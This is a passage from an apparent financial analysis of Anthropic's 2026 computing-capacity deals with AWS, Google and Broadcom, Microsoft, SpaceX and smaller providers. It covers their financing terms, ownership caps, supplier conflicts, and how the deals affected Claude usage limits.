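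If Anthropic had to meet the milestones, the facility would reward it for using more of AWS, but if Amazon has to meet them, the money becomes available at about the time Anthropic's bills for new chips start to rise. Anthropic doesn't have to take the money. When it does, it gives Amazon convertible notes or, now that Anthropic is a listed company, shares.

Later reports put the facility at $15 billion. Amazon had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future funding rounds, and any such investment would be deducted from the $20 billion. Anthropic's May round included $5 billion from Amazon that had been "previously committed", according to an announcement by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. According to EconoTimes, a later Amazon report lists $18 billion invested in total, which equals the original $8 billion plus $5 billion in April and $5 billion in May. Amazon therefore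 almost certainly used its option in May. At that round's valuation of $965 billion, the $5 billion bought about 0.5 per cent of Anthropic.

The facility closes 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so Anthropic has until about May 2029 to draw the money, when the AWS agreement will have almost seven years left. The closing date is one of the few clues to the delivery schedule after 2026, because the companies presumably expected Amazon to reach most of the milestones by then.

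### The 12 per cent cap

The financing agreements limit Amazon to 12 per cent of Anthropic, although Amazon can waive the limit. Zinner reports that $6.2 billion of Amazon's older notes had not converted into shares because conversion would have taken Amazon over the limit. These notes pay no interest. When they fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to keep money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. That money probably includes payments AWS collects from customers who buy Claude through its marketplace.

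In November, Anthropic nevertheless projected that Amazon would own 14.7 per cent after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The simplest explanation is that Amazon waived the cap. Amazon still left some of its notes unconverted, and converting all of them would have raised its stake to 23.8 per cent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

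Even a stake of that size would give Amazon little control. Its shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes unless Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters.

Liverance (2026) calculated in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* that Amazon's 1.92 billion shares were worth $159 billion at the listing price of $83. Most of the gain came from the early notes, which convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share. At $83 a share, each dollar of those notes became $16 to $40 of stock.

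### The case that shortage drove the deal

Anthropic linked the agreement to strain on its systems. In the announcement, Dario Amodei said the company had to build infrastructure to "keep pace with rapidly growing demand". The announcement came 25 days after Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would run down faster at peak hours. It included a promise of new capacity within three months, and Amazon's later financing depends on the delivery of more capacity.

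Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A company has good reason to present a huge bill as the result of its popularity. Negotiations over a contract this large could easily have begun before the worst weeks of March and April. Linking the financing to deliveries would also make sense for a customer that had enough chips and wanted to grow.

The Trainium2 deliveries are better evidence, because they suggest that Anthropic needed chips quickly. It took "significant" extra Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter, when a buyer with time to spare would have had good reason to wait for the more efficient Trainium3, due in volume later in 2026.

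The shortage therefore explains well why Anthropic wanted an agreement in April and took older chips first, but not why most of the 5 gigawatts would come after 2026 or why Anthropic promised to keep paying until 2036.

### What else Anthropic wanted

Anthropic's fear of a future shortage explains the size of the deal better than the shortage that spring did. Amazon had promised some of its Trainium capacity to OpenAI in February. If Anthropic had waited, Amazon could have promised more of its future chips to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) similarly presented the agreement as a move in a race that the companies with the most compute were likely to win.

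Price is another likely motive. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the announcement that its chips offer high performance "at significantly lower cost". Jassy had an interest in promoting the chips, but Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, had already rated Trainium best on memory bandwidth relative to total cost of ownership, which includes the cost of running a chip as well as buying it. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read stored data. A chip has to read much of the model and the stored context from memory to write each new token, so bandwidth often limits how fast it can answer. Cheap bandwidth therefore suits Anthropic, whose customers run long agent jobs.

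The new contract also covers how well the chips work. Amazon says its earlier arrangement with Anthropic included the use of AWS chips, and the amended one includes "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips". Amazon has not published these obligations, but it is most likely guaranteeing some level of performance. A guarantee would be valuable to Anthropic, which agreed to pay for chips that Amazon had not yet built. OpenAI's agreement includes similar obligations, so Anthropic may not have had to negotiate hard for them.

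Claude already ran on Trainium, so Anthropic could put new Amazon chips to use quickly, which helps explain why it chose Amazon as a supplier. But Claude also ran on Google's and Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic's existing work on Trainium didn't require a ten-year commitment.

The April agreement also gave Anthropic another way to sell Claude besides Bedrock. AWS customers would get the Claude Platform, Anthropic's full set of developer tools, through their existing AWS accounts, with the same bill and access controls and no separate contract with Anthropic. This can save a large company months of approvals.

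Sales through all cloud marketplaces grew from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2025, EconoTimes reports. In the first nine months of 2026 they made up 44 per cent, or roughly $14.6 billion. A good relationship with AWS is valuable to Anthropic, but sales can explain only a small part of the deal, because Anthropic had already sold Claude through Bedrock for three years without a $100 billion commitment.

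Raising money for training is the weakest of these motives. Amazon paid less in April than the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter, and other investors were offering a much higher price for Anthropic's shares. As of June, Anthropic still had most of the $141 billion it had ever raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though much of that money arrived after April.

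By November, Anthropic needed Amazon's remaining $15 billion even less. According to Anthropic (2026), it had received $91.6 billion from its stock market listing and about $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven suppliers, which did not include Amazon. The facility is still useful as insurance in case investors lose interest in AI, but Anthropic could have signed the AWS agreement without it.

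### What Amazon wanted

Amazon was spending heavily before it knew who would use all of its new data centres. It spent $44.2 billion on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $25.0 billion a year earlier, and its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $119.1 billion in three months. At the end of March, customers had committed to buy about $364 billion of services under long-term contracts, mostly from AWS. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum would add about 30 per cent to that total.

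AWS also needed to show that it could compete in AI. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that AWS supplied about 60 per cent of Amazon's profits but was struggling to repeat its earlier success in renting out AI chips. Microsoft was adding more new cloud revenue each quarter, and Google was catching up. Having two leading AI developers use Trainium would be Amazon's best advertisement for it. Amazon also avoids buying Nvidia's chips for each server it fills with its own.

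Amazon's existing stake in Anthropic gave it a further reason to keep the company supplied with compute. Amazon valued the stake at $74.2 billion at the end of March. A 15 per cent fall would have cost it about $11 billion, about the same as Anthropic's average minimum annual payment. If customers had left because Claude kept failing or running out of capacity, Amazon could have lost more on its stake than it earned from a year of the contract.

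Amazon's agreement with OpenAI shows which parts of the Anthropic deal were unusual.

| | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invested at the start | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Possible later investment | Up to $20 billion | $35 billion |
| What triggers it | Amazon delivers capacity and Anthropic asks for the money | OpenAI meets milestones or lists its shares, or Amazon chooses to invest early |
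| New AWS commitment | At least $110 billion over ten years | $100 billion over eight years, added to an earlier $38 billion |
| Trainium capacity | Up to 5 GW | About 2 GW |
| New commitment per dollar of possible investment | $4.40 | $2.00 |

Amazon's deals with Anthropic and OpenAI both combine an investment, a long spending commitment and the use of Amazon's chips, and The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* calls the OpenAI investment "near-identical". But Anthropic promised more than twice as much spending as OpenAI did for each dollar Amazon might invest, and only its later financing depends on Amazon delivering capacity.

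OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic and was raising its users' limits that spring while Anthropic was cutting them, yet OpenAI signed the same kind of agreement with Amazon. A severe shortage was therefore not necessary for such a deal, although it may have made Anthropic more willing to accept Amazon's terms.

### Why ten years

The agreement's long term fits Amazon's obligations better than Anthropic's shortage. Amazon's operating leases, which cover warehouses and shops as well as data centres, had an average of 10.0 years left at the end of March. Amazon also buys electricity under contracts that can last 20 years, and the largest group of these it reports had about 15 years left on average. Its long-term customer contracts averaged only 5.5 years. A customer that commits until 2036 reduces the risk that Amazon will still be paying for buildings and power after its customers leave.

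The ten-year term also helped Anthropic by lowering its minimum yearly spending. A five-year contract for the same total would require an average of $22 billion a year, twice as much. But ten years was long by Anthropic's standards, since it committed to Google and Microsoft only until 2033.

The shortage may have indirectly affected the agreement's ten-year term, because a customer that needs chips by July can't bargain as hard as one that can wait a year. But urgency alone did not force Anthropic to accept ten years. Its later deal with SpaceX also supplied chips quickly, and it allowed Anthropic to leave after a few months. However, a supplier building new data centres needs a longer commitment than one renting out an existing site.

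### Whether the money goes in a circle

A news report on the April deal, *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon*, says in its headline that Anthropic will use the money to buy Amazon's chips. Critics call this circular financing. If Amazon pays $5 billion for Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the money on AWS, Amazon gets its cash back, records $5 billion of sales as it provides the services, and keeps the shares. Amazon still has to pay for the chips and electricity, so in effect it exchanges computing for part of Anthropic. That can be a good trade, but the sales look like ordinary customer demand even though Amazon supplied the money.

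Amazon described the first $5 billion as separate from the spending commitment, and Anthropic could use it for salaries or chips. The remaining $15 billion is much more clearly tied to the commitment, because it becomes available only as Amazon delivers capacity that Anthropic has to pay for.

In its prospectus, quoted by EconoTimes, Anthropic acknowledges that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon also records gains when Anthropic's valuation rises. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded gains of about $16.8 billion, primarily on Anthropic, equal to 42 per cent of its pre-tax profit. These gains brought in no cash, and a lower valuation could reverse many of them.

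The main reply is that the customers are real. Ojha argues in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* that Anthropic was limiting Claude Code because people were using it, not because cloud companies had invented the demand. Full servers alone wouldn't prove that the business works, since free users and subscribers on flat fees can fill them too. But about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who paid for each use, and in the first half of 2026 it took in far more than it spent on serving them.

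Defenders also point out that the $110 billion minimum is more than four times the $25 billion that Amazon might invest from April 2026 onwards. This is true over the full ten years, but the argument is weaker for the early ones. If the minimum is spread evenly, about $33 billion of it falls before the facility closes in May 2029, and Amazon's $25 billion could cover three-quarters of that.

Anthropic is unlikely to need so much help, since its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was also about $33 billion. But that revenue has to pay for much more than AWS. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments to all its suppliers at roughly $800 billion. Sales at the 2026 level would comfortably cover Amazon's bill, but they would have to keep growing fast to cover all of Anthropic's bills.

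The more serious problem is that the cloud companies depend heavily on two customers. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, claims in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than 70 per cent of AI computing capacity and revenue. His capacity figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that the five leading developers together used less than half. This dependence is clearer in the cloud companies' future orders. Parekh reports in a post that the two companies make up more than half of a total of about $2 trillion. If Amazon's $364 billion in future orders includes both OpenAI commitments, adding Anthropic's minimum would bring the two companies' share to about half of Amazon's total.

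PitchBook (2026) warns that Anthropic would lose both investment and revenue if Amazon or Google pulled back, because each is a major source of both. Amazon faces a similar risk if demand for Claude falls. Its shares in Anthropic would lose value just as Anthropic found it harder to pay for AWS, and Amazon would have to find other customers for gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon puts its maximum loss on investments such as Anthropic at roughly their recorded value plus any money it has promised, but that figure excludes the data centres it is building to serve those companies.

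## Anthropic's other sources of computing capacity

The AWS agreement was one of three big computing deals that Anthropic announced within a month. Anthropic announced an order for several gigawatts of Google's TPUs on 6 April 2026, signed with AWS two weeks later, and rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre on 6 May. It had already ordered capacity from Microsoft, and by the autumn it was also buying from smaller suppliers and leasing chips and buildings through partners.

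### Google and Broadcom

Google designs its TPUs with help from Broadcom, a chip company that also supplies the finished hardware. Anthropic's October 2025 deal with Google reportedly covered up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

The 2026 agreement was several times larger. Anthropic (2026) first described it as "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, mostly in the United States and starting in 2027. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, called it "our most significant compute commitment to date". A month later the company gave the size as 5 gigawatts. Inter Capital puts Broadcom's part at about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031, which would leave about 1.5 gigawatts for Google to supply itself.

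None of this could help subscribers who were reaching their Claude usage limits in March and April. Anthropic signed the Google deal during a shortage, but the chips would only start arriving the following year, so it must have been planning for later growth as well. The Information's description of Anthropic as having "scrambled" for deals with SpaceX, Google and others therefore fits the SpaceX deal much better than the Google one.

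Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google was about $114.5 billion in the prospectus of 26 October 2026. It rose to about $121.3 billion in the amendment of 2 November, Rijo reports. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the same figure for the amendment of 10 November. The contract runs from April 2026 to July 2033, so the minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, about 1.5 times Amazon's. As with Amazon, Anthropic owes a true-up if it spends less than the minimum, and it can leave only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

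Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) had cited a much higher figure in May, $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year, from a report in The Information. Zinner points out that the two figures may not cover the same agreements. The $200 billion could include spending that Anthropic expected above its minimum, or other orders for TPUs.

One of Anthropic's orders is for capacity that Google and other providers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates that it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on the price and how much capacity arrives. It leaves this estimate out of its table of contractual obligations.

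Google is also an investor. Under an agreement signed in March, it bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access to the additional money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer funding tied to the revenue targets. If Claude's sales fell, Anthropic could therefore lose access to some of this money when it needed it. Amazon's remaining $15 billion, by contrast, becomes available as Amazon delivers capacity.

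### Microsoft and Nvidia

In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which would run Claude on Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If both invested the full amount, the money would cover half of the original order.

By October 2026 the order had grown to a minimum of $44.9 billion, and the November amendment kept that figure. The spending period began that month, a year after the companies signed, which fits Dario Amodei's estimate that a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve. The period ends in May 2033 according to Zinner and in June according to Sean, so the minimum averages about $6.7 billion a year.

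Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. That right may prove useful, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late, though it did not link the delay to Anthropic. If Anthropic cancelled, it would not pay for the missing chips but would have to find others.

### SpaceX

Colossus 1 gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month. TechInformed reports that SpaceX had already built the site and filled it with H100, H200 and GB200 GPUs. Anthropic promised that the capacity would directly benefit Claude Pro and Max subscribers, and it raised their limits the same day. It made no such promise about the AWS capacity, which it planned to split between training and serving customers.

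Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX grew quickly. On 20 May SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, with lower fees for the first two months. By then the deal also covered part of a second site, Colossus 2. The companies had signed more agreements by October, when Anthropic's prospectus gave a maximum of $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected to receive all the capacity by December 2026 and then to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the average yearly minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined.

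Anthropic is unlikely to have to pay the full amount, because either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic could leave the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

A rough calculation shows how little of the $120.5 billion is firm. Suppose Anthropic gives notice as soon as it can but pays the full $3.1 billion in each of the eight months from October 2026 to May 2027:

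8 × $3.1 billion = $24.8 billion.

SpaceX earned another $5.0 billion in the third quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. May and June cost at most $2.5 billion at the original monthly fee. The total is about $32 billion, just over a quarter of the maximum. The true figure would be lower because SpaceX was still adding capacity in the autumn and the first agreement would end before the second.

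The short notice period is also a risk for Anthropic because SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, can take back the capacity for which Anthropic pays its largest monthly fee. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. That is less than two months of fees, and finding enough spare chips elsewhere in 90 days could be harder than paying for the move. However, SpaceX has a good reason to keep Anthropic as a customer, since the yearly value of the commitment equals 63 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

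Anthropic also expressed interest in several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit. It didn't order any.

### Smaller providers

Anthropic also buys computing capacity from neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips), including Nscale, Lambda and CoreWeave. Akamai, best known for a network that speeds up websites, has a seven-year contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, is due to supply 2 gigawatts of its MI450 chips and may invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Forkast.

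In a rare price estimate, 22V Research (2026), a firm that advises investors, puts recent deals with Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt per year for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. That is about $16 billion per gigawatt per year, slightly above Amodei's range of $10 billion to $15 billion.

These contracts are less certain than those with the large cloud providers. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs. Nscale's deal with Anthropic is worth about 23 times its revenue each year, so lenders have to rely heavily on Anthropic's promise to pay. About $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its site, and the AMD commitment depends on price and financing. Another supplier, Volta, was seven months old, and its arrangement relies on a $1.3 billion letter of credit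 from J.P. Morgan.

In November Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that some capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its partners could not borrow. A week earlier Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had written that debt markets were almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He predicted that many neoclouds would fail or merge. He had an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with them for customers. But Anthropic disclosed the same risk, and a company of Amazon's size is much less exposed to it.

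### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic uses the name Anthropic Direct for capacity it leases in dedicated data centres instead of buying from a cloud provider. Its partners find the land and power, provide the buildings and run them, and Anthropic rents the chips inside.

The approach grew out of a November 2025 plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres with Fluidstack, a data centre developer. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. The debt pays for five Fluidstack data centres and more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs, and lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped. TeraWulf, another partner, has signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which it will deliver during 2027 and 2028.

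The financing for the TPUs works like this:

1. Investors lend money to a company that exists only to own the chips.
2. That company buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic puts them in data centres that its other partners run.
4. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If it stops paying, Broadcom has agreed, on certain conditions, to support much of the debt.

Epoch AI puts this debt at roughly $35 billion, and Augment describes a deal of about $36 billion that works the same way. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the plan. Few lenders would have lent that much on its credit alone, but Broadcom's backing made the loans much safer.

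Broadcom also offers Anthropic credit of its own. An Anthropic subsidiary rents equipment from Broadcom for quarterly fees. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of those fees with notes instead of cash, according to Rijo. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during a breach, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. After five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion on a $1 billion note at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

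This is expensive for a company that had raised more than $100 billion by November. But in March Anthropic had much less cash and no guarantee that investors would provide more, so the credit was probably meant as insurance.

The main attraction of Anthropic Direct is that Anthropic can reserve buildings early and order chips later. It tells investors that it delays commitments to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". 22V Research estimates that a powered shell, a building with electricity but no chips, costs about $2 million per megawatt per year, or $2 billion a year for 1 gigawatt. The complete service from a neocloud costs $16 billion a year for the same capacity, so if demand is lower than expected, Anthropic is left paying about an eighth as much.

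This partly solves the problem that Amodei described in February, when he feared that ordering too much compute could bankrupt the company. Anthropic could still spend years paying for an empty building under a 20-year lease, and it may struggle to get chips at short notice while the industry is short of them.

The $2 billion figure is also close to the AWS minimum, which works out to $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year for 5 gigawatts. By 22V Research's estimate, that amount would pay for the buildings and power but almost none of the chips, which is another sign that the minimum is not the full price.

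Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years for Anthropic Direct, before interest. This is a different sum from the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for later TPU capacity. She dates the first commitments to around the end of September 2026, although the Fluidstack plan and the Broadcom notes are older.

### The main contracts compared

The minimums in the table come from the amendment of 2 November 2026. The SpaceX maximum and the rent for Anthropic Direct come from the October filing.

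| Supplier | Signed | Chips and capacity | Start and term | Minimum | Maximum | Estimate or scheduled payment | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | April 2026 | Trainium, up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 | $110.0 billion | – | – | Serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Google, with Broadcom | March 2026, announced in April | TPUs, 5 GW starting in 2027 | April 2026 to July 2033 (Google contract) | $121.3 billion (Google only) | – | – | Serious breach that Google fails to fix |
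| Google and others, later TPUs | By October 2026 | TPUs | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | – | – | $125 billion to $150 billion | Not reported |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Nvidia GPUs, first order worth $30 billion | November 2026 to May or June 2033 | $44.9 billion | – | – | Serious unfixed breach, or block by block if undelivered |
| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Nvidia GPUs, over 300 MW at Colossus 1 and more elsewhere | May 2026 into 2029 | – | $120.5 billion | $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | 90 days' notice after January and March 2027 |
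| Anthropic Direct | November 2025 onwards | Leased chips, including TPUs | Five years for chips, up to 20 for sites | – | – | $125.2 billion | Varies by lease |

Adding the rows together could count some chips twice, because the reported terms don't show how much of the 5 gigawatts of TPUs is in Google's cloud and how much is equipment that Anthropic leases.

SpaceX was the fastest supplier. AWS promised extra Trainium2 capacity in the quarter it signed and nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year. Microsoft's contract took a year to start, and most of the Google and Broadcom capacity and the leased sites were due in 2027 or later.

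Anthropic pays more for compute it can get quickly. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but the amount is almost the same as SpaceX's revenue from the customer that Bloomberg identified. Anthropic redacted the price of its TPUs from the exhibits to its prospectus, and the price of Trainium is also private, so outsiders can't rank the long-term suppliers by cost.

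The AWS minimum commitment is the longest of the three, by almost three years. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, about two-thirds of the total it tracks for the company. It classes no other AI company's contracts that way, but most of OpenAI's terms are not public.

Anthropic plans to replace its more expensive short-term capacity as its leased sites open. Cape Fear Advisors sees a possible gap between the two. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements in spring 2027, but Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of its $213.8 billion in conditional commitments after September 2027. If SpaceX ended the agreements early, Anthropic might have to wait months for some of the replacement capacity.

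### Running Claude on several kinds of chip

Using Trainium, TPUs and GPUs lets Anthropic buy from more companies. If it had stayed with Nvidia alone, it could not have used either of its two 5-gigawatt agreements. The variety only partly protects it from a shortage, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. A problem at TSMC could delay several of Anthropic's suppliers at once.

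Having several suppliers also improves Anthropic's bargaining position, at least before it signs. After that, it owes any minimum it has promised, even if it moves work elsewhere. Its influence also varies with the size of the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the yearly value of each commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue and got 1.5 per cent for Amazon, 2.1 per cent for Microsoft, 4.1 per cent for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 39 per cent for Akamai. The three big clouds could therefore replace Anthropic's business much more easily than Akamai could.

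The third benefit is resilience. If one supplier has a fault, Anthropic can move work to another, provided it has spare chips there. Anthropic said in its April announcement that using several platforms also lets it match each job to the most suitable chip. A job that spends most of its time reading from memory may suit a chip with cheap memory bandwidth, while another may need the fastest arithmetic.

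Anthropic's orchestration layer makes these choices, and Forlini reports that it keeps costs down and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. But it can send a request only to chips that have the right model loaded, in a version that engineers have adapted and tested for that hardware. Some customers in finance, health care and government also need their data to stay in a particular region.

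These limits can leave some chips idle while others are full. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 100 units of capacity on each of Trainium, TPUs and GPUs. Customers want 150 units of an older model that runs on Trainium and TPUs, and 130 units of a new model that so far runs only on GPUs. Total demand is 280 units and total capacity is 300, but the GPUs can serve only 100 units of the new model. The company turns away 30 units of work while 50 units of Trainium and TPU capacity sit idle.

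If engineers adapt the new model to TPUs, the company can serve all 280 units. This adds usable capacity without adding chips, but the company has to repeat the work for each new model and hardware generation, and check every platform for bugs like the one that affected Claude on TPUs in 2025. For a small company, the cost would probably outweigh the benefit. But Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so using its chips 1 per cent more efficiently would have saved it nearly $100 million.

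### What AWS offers that the others do not

SpaceX could do at least as much as AWS to relieve the shortage in 2026, and it delivered its first big site sooner. Anthropic expected to be paying SpaceX $37 billion a year by December. At 22V Research's figure of $16 billion per gigawatt-year, that would rent about 2.3 gigawatts. Even at twice that price, it would rent about 1.2 gigawatts, slightly more than the nearly 1 gigawatt that AWS promised by the same date.

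AWS offered a large amount of capacity in 2026 under a ten-year contract, which should make it cheaper and easier to rely on than short-term rental. SpaceX could provide capacity as quickly, but its agreement is less secure because it can leave on 90 days' notice. Google offered a similar amount of capacity under a long contract, but its new TPUs would not start arriving until 2027.

Anthropic can rent Nvidia's GPUs from many companies and TPUs through both Google and its leasing partners, but it gets Trainium from Amazon. Anthropic works with Amazon's engineers on future versions of the chip, and Amazon has contractual obligations about how well its chips perform. The reported terms of the Google, Microsoft and SpaceX contracts include no similar obligation.

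AWS also remained Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner. Anthropic repeated this when it announced the TPU agreement in April and when it raised money in May. This description has become harder to interpret because Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is now larger than the one to Amazon, and its monthly bill from SpaceX is set to be more than three times the average it must pay AWS each month.

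Sales are a weaker distinction, because Google's and Microsoft's clouds sell Claude too, although the April agreement also brought the Claude Platform to AWS.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic capacity, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. They could keep scarce chips for themselves, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could also "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute, which "could inform their competitive strategies".

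The warning is plausible because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has ordered and when they are due. From this it could guess how fast Claude is growing or when Anthropic plans a large training run. Google has the most direct conflict, because each TPU it rents to Anthropic is unavailable for Gemini, one of Claude's main rivals.

Each supplier also has money at stake in Anthropic's success. Google's agreements cap its holding at 14.99 per cent, although Google can waive the cap. Google's shares, like Amazon's, carry almost no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's nonvoting stock as "primarily strategic business partners". The limits on voting keep suppliers from using their shares to steer the company, but do not stop them from delivering chips late or charging more in the next contract.

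Anthropic Direct reduces this dependence because the cloud providers do not run the data centres. But much of the equipment Anthropic leases consists of TPUs, so it still relies on Google's designs and on Broadcom. 22V Research expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade, with Nvidia's share peaking in 2027. If those shares refer to electrical power, Anthropic's whole fleet would have to exceed about 17 gigawatts for it to use all 5 gigawatts of its Trainium capacity.

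In August 2026 Anthropic revealed a plan to develop its own chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). The chip could eventually make Anthropic less dependent on Google's and Amazon's designs. However, its engineers would have another kind of hardware to support, and the company would still need to find a manufacturer with the capacity to make it.

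## Whether capacity caught up, and what it cost

On 6 May 2026, 16 days after it announced the AWS agreement, Anthropic raised the limits for many of its paying customers. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists three changes, all effective that day:

- Claude Code's five-hour limits doubled for Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise customers.
- Claude Code sessions no longer ran down faster at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers.
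- API customers got considerably higher rate limits for the Opus models.

At peak hours, the effects of the first two changes multiplied. In the earlier illustrative example, a subscriber had 100 units per session and each task used 15, which was enough for about 6.7 tasks. With 200 units and 10 per task, the subscriber could finish 20, three times as many.

The announcement doesn't mention the weekly limit. If that limit stayed the same, a subscriber who used to reach it after ten full sessions would now reach it after five. The change was therefore much more useful to people who work in bursts than to those who ran agents all day, every day.

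Anthropic said the changes would help its "most dedicated customers". It offered nothing to free users, whose peak-hour allowance it had also cut in March.

### How much of the relief came from AWS

Anthropic gave SpaceX most of the credit. Dario Amodei said on stage that the SpaceX deal was intended to raise the limits for Pro and Max subscribers, Ars Technica reported. In its written announcement, Anthropic also credited "our other recent compute deals" and listed four. Of these, only the AWS agreement is likely to have added much capacity by May. Google's new TPUs were due to start arriving in 2027, the spending period in the Microsoft contract had not begun, and most of the sites Anthropic was leasing through partners were not ready.

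AWS had probably not added much by then either. The May announcement describes the nearly 1 gigawatt due from Amazon in 2026 as new capacity. If it arrived at a steady rate between 20 April and 31 December, AWS would have added about 60 megawatts by 6 May and 180 megawatts by 6 June. SpaceX's Colossus 1 was due to provide more than 300 megawatts by about that date. At that rate, AWS would not have matched Colossus 1 until early July, and some of the AWS capacity was meant for training.

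Amazon may have delivered faster than this at first, since it had promised "significant" Trainium2 capacity before the end of June. The new limits also took effect before all of Colossus 1 was available, so Anthropic must have used other chips to cover part of the first few weeks, and some of those may have been new ones from AWS. Still, SpaceX probably provided most of the extra capacity for subscribers in May and June.

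### What AWS had delivered by the autumn

In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, over half of them Trainium. Its chips business, which also includes Graviton and Nitro chips, had passed a run rate of $20 billion a year. Three months later, Amazon (2026) put the run rate above $25 billion and again mentioned Anthropic's multi-gigawatt commitment. The second-quarter statement came out on 30 July, ten days after the end of the three months in which Anthropic had promised "meaningful compute", but it doesn't give the amount of capacity delivered to Anthropic.

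Amazon (2026) reported on 29 October that AWS's third-quarter sales rose 39 per cent from a year earlier, to $46.0 billion, and that Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens. Most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium, so Amazon must have brought much more of it into use. But the token count covers every model on Bedrock, including OpenAI's, and more efficient software would also raise it.

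Neither Amazon nor Anthropic appears to have published how much capacity Amazon has delivered since April, so as of early December it was unclear whether Amazon would meet its target of nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year.

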